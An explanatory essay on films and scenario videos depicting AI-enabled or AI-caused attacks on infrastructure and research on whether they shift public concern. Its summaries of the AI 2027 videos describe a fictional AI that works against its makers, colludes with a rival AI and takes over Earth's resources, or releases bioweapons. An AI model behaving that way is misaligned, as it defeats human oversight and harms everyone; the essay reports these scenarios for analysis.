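# Films and scenario videos of AI attacks on national infrastructure, and their effect on public concern about AI

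## What these films show and who makes them

In *Leave the World Behind*, which Netflix released in late 2023, a family on holiday on Long Island loses phone service and then television. The owners of their rented house arrive and report a blackout in Manhattan. An oil tanker with failed navigation runs aground on a public beach, planes crash, and self-driving cars pile up and block the road out. Somebody has attacked the United States, but the characters never learn who, as Coleman (2026) notes in *Hollywood Rehearsed the Collapse Three Times*. In *Ctrl + Alt + Delusion*, the security company Palo Alto Networks divides the plot into three stages. The attackers first isolate people, then cause chaos in many places at once, and finally do nothing, because a population with no information and no clear enemy turns on itself.

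The film belongs to a loose body of work about the failure of national infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, payments, communications, transport and hospitals. Depending on the film, AI, people using AI or ordinary hackers cause the damage. Many are dramatised scenarios, which use characters and events to show a possible harm as if it were happening. Others are scenario videos, in which a narrator describes a forecast or an imagined course of events, sometimes with acted scenes.

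Campaign groups, YouTube channels, studios, broadcasters and at least one government department have made films or scenario videos of AI attacks on national infrastructure. Several of these makers openly want to change what the public or officials think. Some people think the films help viewers grasp a real danger that is otherwise abstract, some think they frighten and mislead, and others doubt that they change much at all.

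### People attacking with AI, and AI out of control

A country could lose its electricity because of AI in two ways. In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI to do things they otherwise could not, or to work faster or at larger scale. For example, a criminal gang might have a model search a utility's control software for flaws and write the code to exploit them. In a loss of control, an AI system causes the harm by acting against the wishes of those who run it, without a human attacker.

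Viewers can easily confuse deliberate attacks using AI with harm from AI that nobody intended, since a blackout looks the same on screen in both cases. The remedies differ. Against attackers, a government can harden the grid, limit who may use the most capable models, and pursue the people responsible. Police work doesn't help when nobody meant any harm, and the obvious measures then concern how companies build, test and release their systems. A viewer who comes away from a film about hackers with a general unease about "AI" is not necessarily more likely to support either set of measures.

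In its article on the 2023 short film *Artificial Escalation*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made almost the same distinction, between "rogue AI" and "malicious use". It then added another possibility, which it considered the most realistic, that people may willingly hand over control while believing they still have it. In such a story, officers under pressure accept the computer's recommendation because they have neither the time nor the understanding to reject it. This is closer to loss of control than to attack, but it happens because of human weakness.

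### Campaign shorts

A campaign short is a brief fictional film that an advocacy group makes, commissions or rewards to persuade people to share its concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has backed several of the best known, including *Slaughterbots* (2017), about autonomous weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* is set in 2032. The United States and China have both built AI into their nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks through which leaders detect an attack and give orders. Both wanted better intelligence and more time to decide. When a crisis begins, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders discover that the new system has sped everything up and left them less time than before, and they lose control of the crisis.

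The film shows a failure of military command rather than of a power station or a bank. Nobody in it uses AI to mount an attack, but the AI speeds up events and the characters believe what it tells them. The institute says such a system should be distrusted because no one has data from real nuclear wars, so developers would have to train it mostly on simulations, and it might respond erratically to anything unexpected. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that two such systems could push each other to extremes, and compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading algorithms sent the US stock market plunging within an hour.

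The film addresses both the public and policymakers. The institute wants viewers to share it and governments to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command. It published a policy primer alongside the film, and the Bulletin's article appeared just before a United Nations Security Council meeting.

*Writing Doom* (2024), by the British film-maker Suzy Shepherd, is set in the writers' room of a television series. The team has to make the next season's villain an artificial superintelligence, an AI more capable than the best human experts at nearly everything. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out how and why such a system might become an enemy. The characters discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but the film shows no disaster.

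Shepherd's film won the $20,000 grand prize in *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a Future of Life Institute contest that drew more than 180 entries. The organisers had not planned to award a grand prize. In the brief, the institute asked for work that would "increase awareness and engagement" and told entrants that this counted for most. It also asked for scientific accuracy and plausibility, reasoning that an unrealistic film was unlikely to make anyone take the issue seriously.

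Shepherd's follow-up short, *Seat at the Table*, has a similar aim and was made for people who know fairly little about AI. It is about a girl who visits her father's AI company and meets its flagship system, which she imagines as a polite and precocious child, while the company's co-founder insists that the newest version is too dangerous to release. Shepherd now thinks that AI stories, including *Writing Doom*, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating", and so wants to make prevention attractive in the next project.

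### Scenario videos

Much of the recent work in this form is based on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. At least three video versions followed that summer.

The longest of these films, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems. It narrates the forecast in a little over half an hour, with interviews. Each generation of OpenBrain's AI helps to build the next, and Chinese spies steal one. The US president orders a retaliatory cyberattack that does little damage. When OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that the latest system is working against its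 makers, a committee of ten has to choose between freezing it and continuing to race.

The narration follows both choices. If the committee races, the American AI conspires with its Chinese counterpart, and the two governments let them design a joint successor. That successor gradually takes over the Earth's resources until humanity dies out. The narrator stresses there is "no sudden apocalypse". If the committee slows down, researchers build a safe system, but a handful of executives and officials control it.

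The harm in the story comes from losing control of the AI through persuasion. Officials keep giving it more authority because it is useful and they fear falling behind. Despite its scale, the story includes no blackouts or frozen banks. People launch its only cyberattack on a country, and the attack has little effect.

80,000 Hours introduced its AI 2027 video in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), saying it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. Chana and Floyd announced the channel that carries the video in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, where they wrote that the aim was to "inform, entertain, and energize". The video also includes several experts who think the forecast is too fast or its happier ending too easy, and its presenter tells viewers that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly this way.

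The BBC World Service's *AI2027*, released on 1 August 2025, is an eight-minute piece of journalism. Its makers illustrated the forecast with mainstream text-to-video AI tools and put the scenario to a critic, who called it not impossible but extremely unlikely to happen soon. The killing is much more explicit than in Floyd's version. The narrator says that in the mid-2030s the AI decides humans are holding it back and releases invisible biological weapons. Floyd's narration names no weapon and attributes extinction to indifference, so viewers of the two films can come away with different ideas of what an AI would do to them, even though both films present the same forecast.

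A third version, *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future*, came from the group Looking Glass Universe in August 2025. According to DigiconAsia's *The projected existential risks of irresponsible AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute supported its production through a fund for digital media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety groups have also approached science educators and popular AI explainers, and that the British nonprofit ControlAI, whose own channel has few viewers, sponsored an episode of the science series *SciShow*. A scenario video that looks independent may therefore have an advocacy group's backing, so these videos differ from campaign shorts more in format than in motive.

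### Studio dramas

Studios make their films mainly to entertain a mass audience, and only secondarily to warn it, if at all. *Leave the World Behind* is a partial exception because of how it was made. Barack and Michelle Obama were among its producers, and the former president sent the director, Sam Esmail, notes on the script. Most were about the characters, but according to Palo Alto Networks, Esmail was alarmed to hear that the disaster was off by only "a few details".

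AI has a small part in that disaster. The attackers hijack the cars' self-driving software and use it against the owners, and nothing in the film suggests that AI planned or ran the operation. A viewer could still easily remember the pile-up as a story about AI, because driverless cars are the most visible AI in the film.

*Zero Day*, a 2025 Netflix conspiracy thriller series, stars Robert De Niro as a former US president who leads an inquiry into a cyberattack. The attack, at the start of the series, shuts down power, phones and transport systems across the country for one minute and kills more than three thousand people. A message on every phone warns that it will happen again. The culprits turn out to be people, including American politicians and a technology executive, rather than an AI. Esmail's next film, *Panic Carefully*, also appears to have human attackers, judging by the trailer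 that Coleman describes, in which a masked hacker wins a following and somebody attacks a stock exchange. It opens in North America in April 2027.

### Official and broadcast dramatisations

Governments and broadcasters have filmed infrastructure attacks for instruction. In the Aurora Generator Test of March 2007, researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory sent a large generator the kind of commands a hacker might send, and filmed the result. In the film, the machine shudders, pieces fly off it, black and white smoke pours out, and it stops.

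The laboratory produced the video of the test, which did not involve AI, for the Department of Homeland Security to show to senior policymakers. The department marked it "Official Use Only", and Vice President Dick Cheney was among those who watched it. Later that year the Associated Press obtained a copy and made the pictures public in a report, which Redmond Channel Partner ran as *U.S. Video Shows Simulated Hacker Attack*.

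The video is mixed evidence. The machine really broke, but the hackers were researchers, and Higgins, in *Video Shows Hack of US Power Grid*, called the result a "graphic dramatization". Stan Johnson, a manager at the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, objected that the video was "not a realistic representation of how the power system would operate". Officials added that they had no evidence of anyone using the flaw against a US utility and that engineers had already fixed it. Amit Yoran, a former US cybersecurity chief, valued the video for its effect on viewers, telling the Associated Press that talk of bits and bytes lacks the impact of "seeing something catch fire".

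The National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout* in 2013 for a general audience. The film imagines a cyberattack, with no role for AI, that leaves the whole United States without power for ten days. The blackout disrupts water, fuel and food deliveries, and public order gradually breaks down. The story is told largely through footage that the characters appear to have shot themselves.

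### The missing film

Few of these works focus on AI attacking infrastructure. When the power grid or phone network fails, the attackers are human and AI plays little or no part. Stories in which AI is the danger tend to end in nuclear war or extinction, and hardly involve the grid.

A search for short films from 2025 and 2026 that centre on people using AI to attack infrastructure found none. The nearest is a scenario video about loss of control, with no human attacker. In *How misaligned AI personas lead to human extinction*, a superhuman AI develops a hostile character, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to do soon after its release, and quietly gains control of critical infrastructure. In March 2026 the AI in Context channel released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which the AI's weapon is a virus. Social Discovery's listing for the YouTube channel *Species* has a May 2026 entry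 called *The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War*, but the title doesn't mention human attackers or infrastructure.

The gap is odd, because AI companies take this event seriously. In *The Day After 2*, a sceptical commentary, Lawson (2026) cites an October 2026 Axios report that the companies were running internal exercises for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet access or even power and water, and they expected it within six to twelve months.

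Researchers cannot have tested how viewers respond to a film that nobody has made, so the evidence has to come from films and messages about nuclear war, climate change, ordinary cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and human extinction through AI. How far those results apply to films about AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure depends on how closely the material resembled such an attack.

### Four ways to measure a change of opinion

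It depends just as much on what the researchers asked afterwards. "The film raised concern about AI" can mean at least four different results. The questions below illustrate each one and are not quoted from any particular poll.

| Measure | What it captures | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether a person thinks of the risk at all without prompting | "What events, if any, could leave the whole country without electricity in the next ten years?" (no list of answers) |
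| Concern | How worried a person claims to be when asked about the risk | "How worried are you that someone will use AI to attack the power grid: very, somewhat, not very, or not at all?" |
| Salience | How high a person ranks the issue among everything else they care about | "Rank these issues by how much they matter to you: the cost of living, health care, crime, climate change, risks from AI." |
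| Support for a policy | Whether a person backs a specific measure | "Would you support or oppose a law requiring government approval before a company releases its most powerful AI models?" |

A concern question names the risk, so it cannot show whether respondents would have thought of it unprompted. They can also easily say they are "very worried" about that risk and ten other things. Salience questions prevent this by making respondents weigh issues against each other. Support for a law also depends on things that have little to do with fear, such as whether respondents trust the government to enforce it and believe it would work.

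Someone who watches *American Blackout* might therefore mention power cuts unprompted the next day and report more worry about them, but still rank them far below paying the rent, and buy bottled water rather than support any law. Researchers who asked only about concern would count the film as a success. If they asked about "AI", they would also need to find out whether the viewer was thinking of hackers or of an AI system that acts against its owners' instructions, since a person can want action against one without thinking about the other.

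## The case that films help people grasp a real danger

Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, turned to film because talks and meetings were not getting across a warning about autonomous weapons. These weapons find, select and attack people without a human making the decision. Russell told Crowder (2017), an interviewer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that researchers were failing to convey the risk to the public, the media and "the people in power who make decisions". A very senior US defence official had assured Russell that the official's experts saw no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

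Russell was warning about people who could launch cheap weapons in enormous numbers, whereas the official was ruling out a loss of control, as with Skynet. Russell reasoned that if somebody so senior had misunderstood, probably everyone else had too, and that a video would make the danger clear. The video, *Slaughterbots*, came out in November 2017.

### The making of *Slaughterbots*

The film lasts just under eight minutes. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone. It has face recognition, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses to blast open a mannequin's skull. The executive boasts that nuclear weapons are now obsolete and that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unidentified attackers then use the drones to kill lawmakers and, according to Common Dreams (2017), college students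 who campaign for human rights. Russell tells viewers at the end that the film shows the result of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have", and that they can still prevent this future.

The drones in *Slaughterbots* do what their owners want, so the film shows an AI-enabled attack rather than a machine rebellion. AI matters because an attacker with ten thousand ordinary drones needs ten thousand pilots, while one with autonomous drones needs only the money to buy them. Russell compared this with Google, which serves a billion customers without employing a billion people, because software can repeat an instruction as often as the hardware allows. He told Crowder that anyone who hands the decision to kill to a machine can have "as much death as you want". *Slaughterbots* doesn't deal with power stations or banks, but a film about criminals using AI to search hundreds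 of utilities for weaknesses at once would also have to explain that AI lets an attack grow without more people.

Russell wrote a one-page outline, then happened to meet people who could produce it. Their script kept little of the outline, and the product launch that opens the film and explains the weapon was entirely the production company's idea. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production. Every drone is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand. The team chose the title from ten or fifteen candidates, partly to avoid the word "drone", which properly means an aircraft with a remote pilot. American officials did not want their own piloted drones drawn into a debate about a treaty. Digital Trends reported that campaigners showed the film that month at an event during United Nations talks in Geneva.

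The institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in November 2021. In it, the weapons have spread to armies and to any group that wants to attack a particular person or population on a large scale. In its press release, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), the institute acknowledged that some critics had called the first film unrealistic. It answered that such weapons had since appeared on the battlefield, but did not name the weapon or the battle. Such claims are hard to settle. Russell has kept the original advertisements for Turkey's Kargu drone, which promise that it can use face recognition to strike people autonomously, but a Turkish ambassador has denied that the Kargu was ever autonomous.

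The sequel also makes a more specific request. The institute wanted a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, as the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends, and Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition. Someone who has just watched a frightening film therefore has a proposed remedy and a small way to help bring it about. The institute counts more than 70 million views for the first film, but that figure doesn't measure what viewers understood.

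### The argument

Russell's reasoning can be set out as four claims, and most campaigners who commission such films rely on something close to them:

1. People discount harms that they cannot picture.
2. A story gives them the picture.
3. The harm in the story could really happen.
4. People who understand the harm will support better rules, and governments will then adopt them.

Russell's anecdote about the defence official fits the claim about discounting only loosely. The official could picture a danger from AI weapons, but the picture came from *Terminator*. Amandeep Gill, the Indian disarmament ambassador, offered the Geneva meeting a similar reassurance, that "the robots are not taking over the world". Two examples are weak evidence about officials in general. But if the mistake is common, film-makers have to replace a picture from an earlier film, which is a somewhat different job from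 the one they describe. A statistic or a legal definition may be poorly suited to it.

August Cole and Peter Singer, who write both novels and policy studies about future wars, make a broader case for fiction in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*. They argue that officials have no frame of reference for a break with the past such as AI, and that a fictional character can guide them through it. They add that people would rather read a gripping story than a white paper, and compare their method to hiding spinach in a child's fruit smoothie.

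Cole and Singer's best example comes close to an attack on infrastructure. The Solarium Commission, which the United States set up to rethink its cybersecurity strategy, had written a 182-page report and feared that Washington would ignore it, as it had ignored long reports on terrorism before the attacks of September 2001. The commission opened the report with a short story, "A Warning From Tomorrow", in which a congressional staff member has to draft a law after a massive series of cyberattacks on the capital. The intended readers had the same job, and the commission's proposals for avoiding the disaster came straight after the story. Cole and Singer have a financial interest in the method, since they sell novels and briefings based on it, and the story's place at the front of the report does not show how many of the proposals it helped to pass.

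### How a story supplies the picture

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, described it as a merging of attention, mental imagery and feeling, all focused on the events of the story.

Absorption in a story could change beliefs in several ways. Immersed readers less easily recall facts that contradict the story, and they are reluctant to stop and argue with it because that would interrupt their immersion. Green and Brock drew here on a theory that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. A story can also feel rather like direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes. Readers also grow attached to the characters and give more weight to what those characters experience and believe.

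To test this, Green and Brock had people read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. Readers then rated their own absorption, for example whether they could picture themselves at the scene. Among 97 participants, the more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to what the story implied. In a second experiment, with 69 participants, absorbed readers also noticed fewer false notes in the text.

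These results alone could not show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already agreed with a story might find it easier to get lost in. In a later experiment with 258 participants and a different story, Green and Brock therefore gave readers instructions designed to change how absorbed they became. Less absorption led to weaker agreement with the story. Across the experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

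The participants read short texts and were not asked afterwards about AI or whether they supported a law. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, reviewed the later research and concluded that transportation also occurs with films. Researchers now routinely adapt the same questionnaire for film. In one study of film excerpts, viewers' attention narrowed at the most suspenseful moments. Green and Appel also corrected the older idea that absorbed people leave their own lives behind. In another study, the most absorbed people thought more about themselves and the real world.

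Personal experience that fits the story seems to strengthen the effect, while experience that contradicts it can make people critical and less absorbed. An engineer who has spent years in a grid control room may therefore respond quite differently to a film about a blackout than someone without that experience. Winett and Niederdeppe (2021) regard it as well established that stories can persuade, but they too were trying to work out when telling a story helps and when it hinders.

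People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in the 1970s. After a week of news about a plane crash, flying feels more dangerous, although the risk on any one flight has hardly changed. Nobody can remember a real swarm of drones hunting students by their faces, so most people have no example to draw on, but viewers of *Slaughterbots* have a vivid one. Film-makers see this as correcting a tendency to underrate dangers that have not happened yet. But a scene can be easy to recall because it was striking, even if the event it shows is unlikely.

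### Fiction that works like experience

The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave applied these ideas to foreign policy in *Synthetic Experiences* (2017). They proposed that people process a story as though they were witnessing its events, even when those events are unlikely or impossible. The result is a "synthetic experience", a mental picture that people later draw on much as they draw on memories or what they learned from a textbook. It can reinforce or change their views, or displace facts they learned elsewhere. A story can do this partly because it makes something unprecedented look natural. If Daniel and Musgrave are right, a film about an attack that has never happened could give officials something close to the experience they lack.

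Daniel and Musgrave's main example is the thriller writer Tom Clancy, according to the extracts in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018). President Ronald Reagan prepared for the Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev by reading *Red Storm Rising*, Clancy's novel about a non-nuclear war in Europe. Daniel and Musgrave think the book helped persuade Reagan that American conventional forces were strong enough to make nuclear weapons unnecessary. Reagan also recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a good guide to Soviet intentions. Senator Dan Quayle cited it to argue for anti-satellite weapons, and a congressman seeking support for American shipping said it probably had more impact than all the available charts and graphs.

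Several scholars replied to Daniel and Musgrave in *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019). David Sylvan objected that politicians who quote Clancy may have read the novels because they already held those views. Valerie Hudson pointed out that everyone knows many stories, some of them contradictory, and that few stories today are familiar enough for a politician to invoke and be understood. Daniel and Musgrave answered that they had offered a mechanism for other researchers to test, and that the size of the effect had not yet been established.

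The objection about who reads Clancy is serious. Quayle's use of the novel is good evidence that politicians find fiction useful in arguments, but much weaker evidence that the novel changed a vote. Reagan is a better case because he read the book in private, before a decision, and urged another leader to read it when there was no audience to impress. Even so, Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons and might have taken the same proposal to Reykjavik without reading the book.

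People mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory, while still letting some of the fiction influence their attitudes. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that this ability takes more than remembering where one learned something. A viewer might know that StratoEnergetics does not exist and still come away with a new idea of what a small drone can do.

### "A film is not evidence"

Actors and computer graphics can make anything look real, so a convincing disaster on screen is no reason to expect a real one. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military technology, made this complaint about *Slaughterbots*, which he called science fiction in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017).

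Defenders can reply that such a film shows what is possible and what would follow from it, without making any claim about how likely it is. *Why IR Scholars Should Try to Write Fiction* (Clausen, 2017) treats speculative stories as thought experiments. On that reading, *Slaughterbots* is a thought experiment about what would happen if anyone could buy autonomous weapons by the thousand. It shows who could use them, against whom, and how hard it would be to find out who was responsible. A viewer can learn something from this without knowing how likely the scenario is.

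The value of a thought experiment depends on its assumptions, and Cole and Singer have rules for keeping these realistic. Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development. The plot should stay within a generation or so of the present, plans should go wrong as they do in life, and writers should cite their sources. Their novel *Ghost Fleet*, about a future world war, has endnotes. They say an admiral lost sleep over the book because an endnote confirmed that one of its nightmare scenarios, which affected one of his programmes, was real. A film can't easily include endnotes, and *Slaughterbots* relies instead on Russell's word, which viewers have no way to check.

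Russell did give his reasons elsewhere. He told Crowder that the components already existed, and that the weapon would be easier to build than a self-driving car because it could fail half the time and still be useful. He said a good team could, within a few months, make a single drone that found a particular person in a building and delivered a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce the armed version in less than two years.

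No such programme followed. In 2023, Russell told a House of Lords committee that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly autonomous weapons had arrived (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He put this down partly to military caution about breaking the laws of war. His two statements are compatible because the first was about what engineers could build if a government told them to, and the second was about what governments had chosen to do. Experts can be right that a weapon is feasible even when it is unlikely to be built.

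The reply defends the film's argument better than it defends the film's effect on viewers. A scene that comes easily to mind makes an event seem more likely, whatever the film-maker intended, and Green and Brock's readers were about as persuaded by a story they thought was invented as by one they thought was true. A campaigner can say that the public's estimate was too low to begin with, so raising it brings people closer to the truth, but nobody can know that without working out the real likelihood by other means.

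### From understanding to better rules

Russell's hope for a treaty rests on the point about numbers that the film tries to explain. A terrorist with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who are more effective for now. Autonomy becomes worthwhile only with tens of thousands of weapons, and those have to come from factories, which inspectors can find. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet in his account nobody mass-produces them, partly because the treaty requires chemical companies to check who their customers are.

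Viewers who understand this reasoning can see why a ban might work even though some people would break it. If they learn only that killer robots are terrifying, they might just as readily support buying more of them for their own side. In 2017, Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at below 50%.

His remedy would be hard to apply to attacks on infrastructure. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that trying to contain the spread of software was probably futile, and that a ban should apply to the physical weapons. A group that uses AI to break into a power company's network doesn't need physical weapons. The makers of a film about such an attack would have to point viewers towards a different remedy, and could not count on them to work it out from scenes of a blackout.

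### Which claims need testing

All four claims are at least partly empirical, but they call for different kinds of evidence. Psychologists can test whether people underrate harms they cannot picture, and whether a film corrects the error. To test the film, they would have to compare it with a plain written account of the same facts, because comparing it with nothing could not separate the effect of the story from the effect of the information. They would also need to check what viewers had understood, for instance by asking whether the drones in *Slaughterbots* were disobeying anyone, since a viewer who answers yes has made the same mistake as the defence official.

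Engineers and security analysts have to judge separately for each film whether the harm could happen. Audience research can't answer this question, since a skilful film could persuade people of something impossible. Testing the claim about better rules requires a record of what governments did and why, including what they would probably have done anyway. The claim also depends on a value judgement, because two people who agree on every fact about autonomous weapons may still disagree about whether their country should give them up.

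## The case that films frighten and mislead

Paul Scharre agreed with Russell that engineers could build the drones in *Slaughterbots*, but thought the film misled its viewers. Scharre had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. In December 2017, a month after the film's release, he published a critique in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The film had by then drawn more than two million views and dozens of news stories. In the critique's opening, which CNAS reproduces in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre wrote, "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," but he thought the film failed miserably as an argument for a ban.

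Critics' main complaints are that such films get the danger wrong, retell a story of collapse that has already misled governments, frighten people without offering them anything useful to do, and draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Each complaint needs its own answer, because a film can avoid one of these faults and still have another. An accurate film, for example, can still leave its audience feeling helpless.

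### Inaccuracy

According to Scharre, the plot of *Slaughterbots* depends on four assumptions: governments mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody has an effective defence against them, governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and terrorists are capable of large coordinated attacks. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes Scharre as rating these assumptions from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

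All four concern what governments, armies and terrorists would do, not whether the drone would work, and a viewer watching an executive demonstrate the hardware has little reason to question them. Scharre thought the slick production helped to hide these leaps of logic. He called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce", because the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones. He wrote that even chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

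Scharre also doubted that a treaty would help. Terrorists can turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as they can drive ordinary cars into crowds. He considered such small attacks likely and thought the technology was already too common for anyone to prevent them, even with a ban.

Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, asked in a debate on the website The Conversation why a killer would bother with the drones in the film. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. Terrorists in Germany, France and the UK had killed dozens with ordinary vehicles. Lee thought that terrorist organisations and most armies could not afford to kill selectively by drone on a mass scale. He likened the film to H. G. Wells's science fiction, which caused panic in the early twentieth century. He also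 expected governments to refuse a ban because they wanted the military advantage, as they had when they refused to outlaw bombing from aircraft at The Hague in 1922–23.

Russell and three colleagues answered Scharre in an article that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes at length. On mass production, they cited the Switchblade, an armed drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan that factories were already making in quantity. They also noted that in 2016 the US Air Force released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and the drones flew as a coordinated swarm. These examples show where the technology was heading, but the Switchblade still needed a radio link to a human operator and the Perdix drones carried no weapons.

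Russell's group disagreed with critics about defences, citing the Blitz. Britain had every reason to find a way to stop German bombers, yet after 40,000 sorties against its major cities, its countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. The group also disagreed with critics about cost. It expected mass-produced killer drones to be cheaper than AK-47 rifles, and calculated that Islamic State, with an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, could probably have bought millions of the drones on the black market. That calculation assumes the drones would be available there, which Scharre disputed.

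The group had a better answer to Scharre's doubts about large coordinated attacks, which was that autonomous weapons need no pilots, so a few people could attack on a scale that only a state could otherwise manage. The way terrorists have organised past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to what they could do with such weapons.

The war in Ukraine has since supported part of each side's case. Choussat (2026) lists nets among the defences now in use, along with radio jamming, microwave weapons and interceptor drones, and notes that only a few drones get past them. Those few still account for 80% of the casualties, and drones carrying explosives can cost as little as $500. Scharre was right that defences would exist, but they have not made small drones harmless, and Lee's argument about cost now looks weaker. Even so, a cheap drone that kills soldiers at the front is still quite different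 from one that picks out a particular student by face. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets*, which applies the lessons of the war to terrorism, concentrates on modified consumer drones, exploding drones that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, and long-range attack drones like the Iranian Shahed.

Scharre (2018) did expect drone attacks by terrorists and rebels to grow larger and more autonomous, and eventually to involve swarms, but not to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, the last round of the exchange, he cited two recent attacks, one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. In the part that CNAS (2018) quotes, he observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree sharply about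 what will happen. He attributed this as much to politics, sociology and the behaviour of institutions as to engineering.

If Scharre is right about that, a film can pass a technical fact-check and still mislead people. A blackout film could show every detail of the malware correctly but be wrong about how quickly engineers would restore the power, or about whether anyone with the skill to attack would want to.

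Steve Wright, Lee's opponent in the Conversation debate, suggested seeing *Slaughterbots* more as a wake-up call about how war could change than as a realistic portrayal. He expected small arms to remain the main tools of political violence for some time. He also answered the complaint that a ban would not bind everyone, noting that the treaty against landmines had halved the estimated number of casualties even though several countries never joined it. But Wright's reading of the film is generous, since Russell appears at the end to tell viewers that its technologies already exist.

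People can also take the danger seriously without wanting the ban. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost autonomous drones, wrote in Lawfare that he feared "the slaughterbots are coming". He wanted governments to pay for research on defences, so that factories could produce anti-drone systems quickly when needed. Viewers can't judge from the film alone whether Russell's remedy or Weaver's is better.

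### Thirty years of cyber-doom

A cyber-doom scenario is an imagined cyberattack whose effects match those of a war or a great natural disaster. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, traced such stories back at least to 1994, when the futurist Alvin Toffler warned that terrorists or hostile states could shut down the whole American banking system by sending signals from abroad. In 2010, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that disabled or destroyed all US infrastructure in fifteen minutes and killed thousands, although nothing close to either scenario had happened by then.

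Lawson, a communication scholar, assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could knock out a country's infrastructure, and asked what people would do next. In cyber-doom stories, society usually falls apart. Advocates of strategic bombing expected the same in the 1920s. One of them, B. H. Liddell Hart, compared a modern country to a body with its nerves exposed, so interdependent that a sudden air attack could overwhelm it.

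Bombing in the Second World War tested this theory. It killed and injured people on a terrible scale, but American and British researchers afterwards found little looting or chaos. Within a day of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored electricity to some areas, and the staff of twelve banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments.

Lawson found the same pattern in peacetime power cuts. In August 2003, a two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, and one report attributed as many as eleven deaths to it. A sociologist who observed New Yorkers found no panic and no rise in crime, and within minutes residents were directing traffic at most junctions. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some people looted, but far more helped one another.

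If this research is right, some of the best-known infrastructure films are wrong about how people would behave after an attack. The attackers' plan in *Leave the World Behind* works only if frightened people turn on each other, and *American Blackout* shows public order breaking down within days. A film-maker could keep the blackout and show neighbours sharing food instead, though that would remove much of the drama.

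Lawson worried more about what officials do when they believe these stories. If they expect the public to panic, they tend to hoard information and take control, which stops people from organising their own rescue. If they think of hacking as war, they make the military responsible for it, although most of what people call cyberwar is crime, espionage or political protest. Lawson's examples included the new US Cyber Command and a proposal by Senator Joseph Lieberman to let the president cut American internet connections to the rest of the world in an emergency. Cutting those connections would have done some of the damage the United States feared from an attack. Ordinary maintenance could also be neglected, even though poor maintenance, rather than an attack, had caused the 2003 blackout.

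The theorists of bombing also influenced policy before anyone could test their predictions. Lawson cites historical work which found that fear of a massive German air attack was a major factor in Britain's decision not to act against Hitler sooner.

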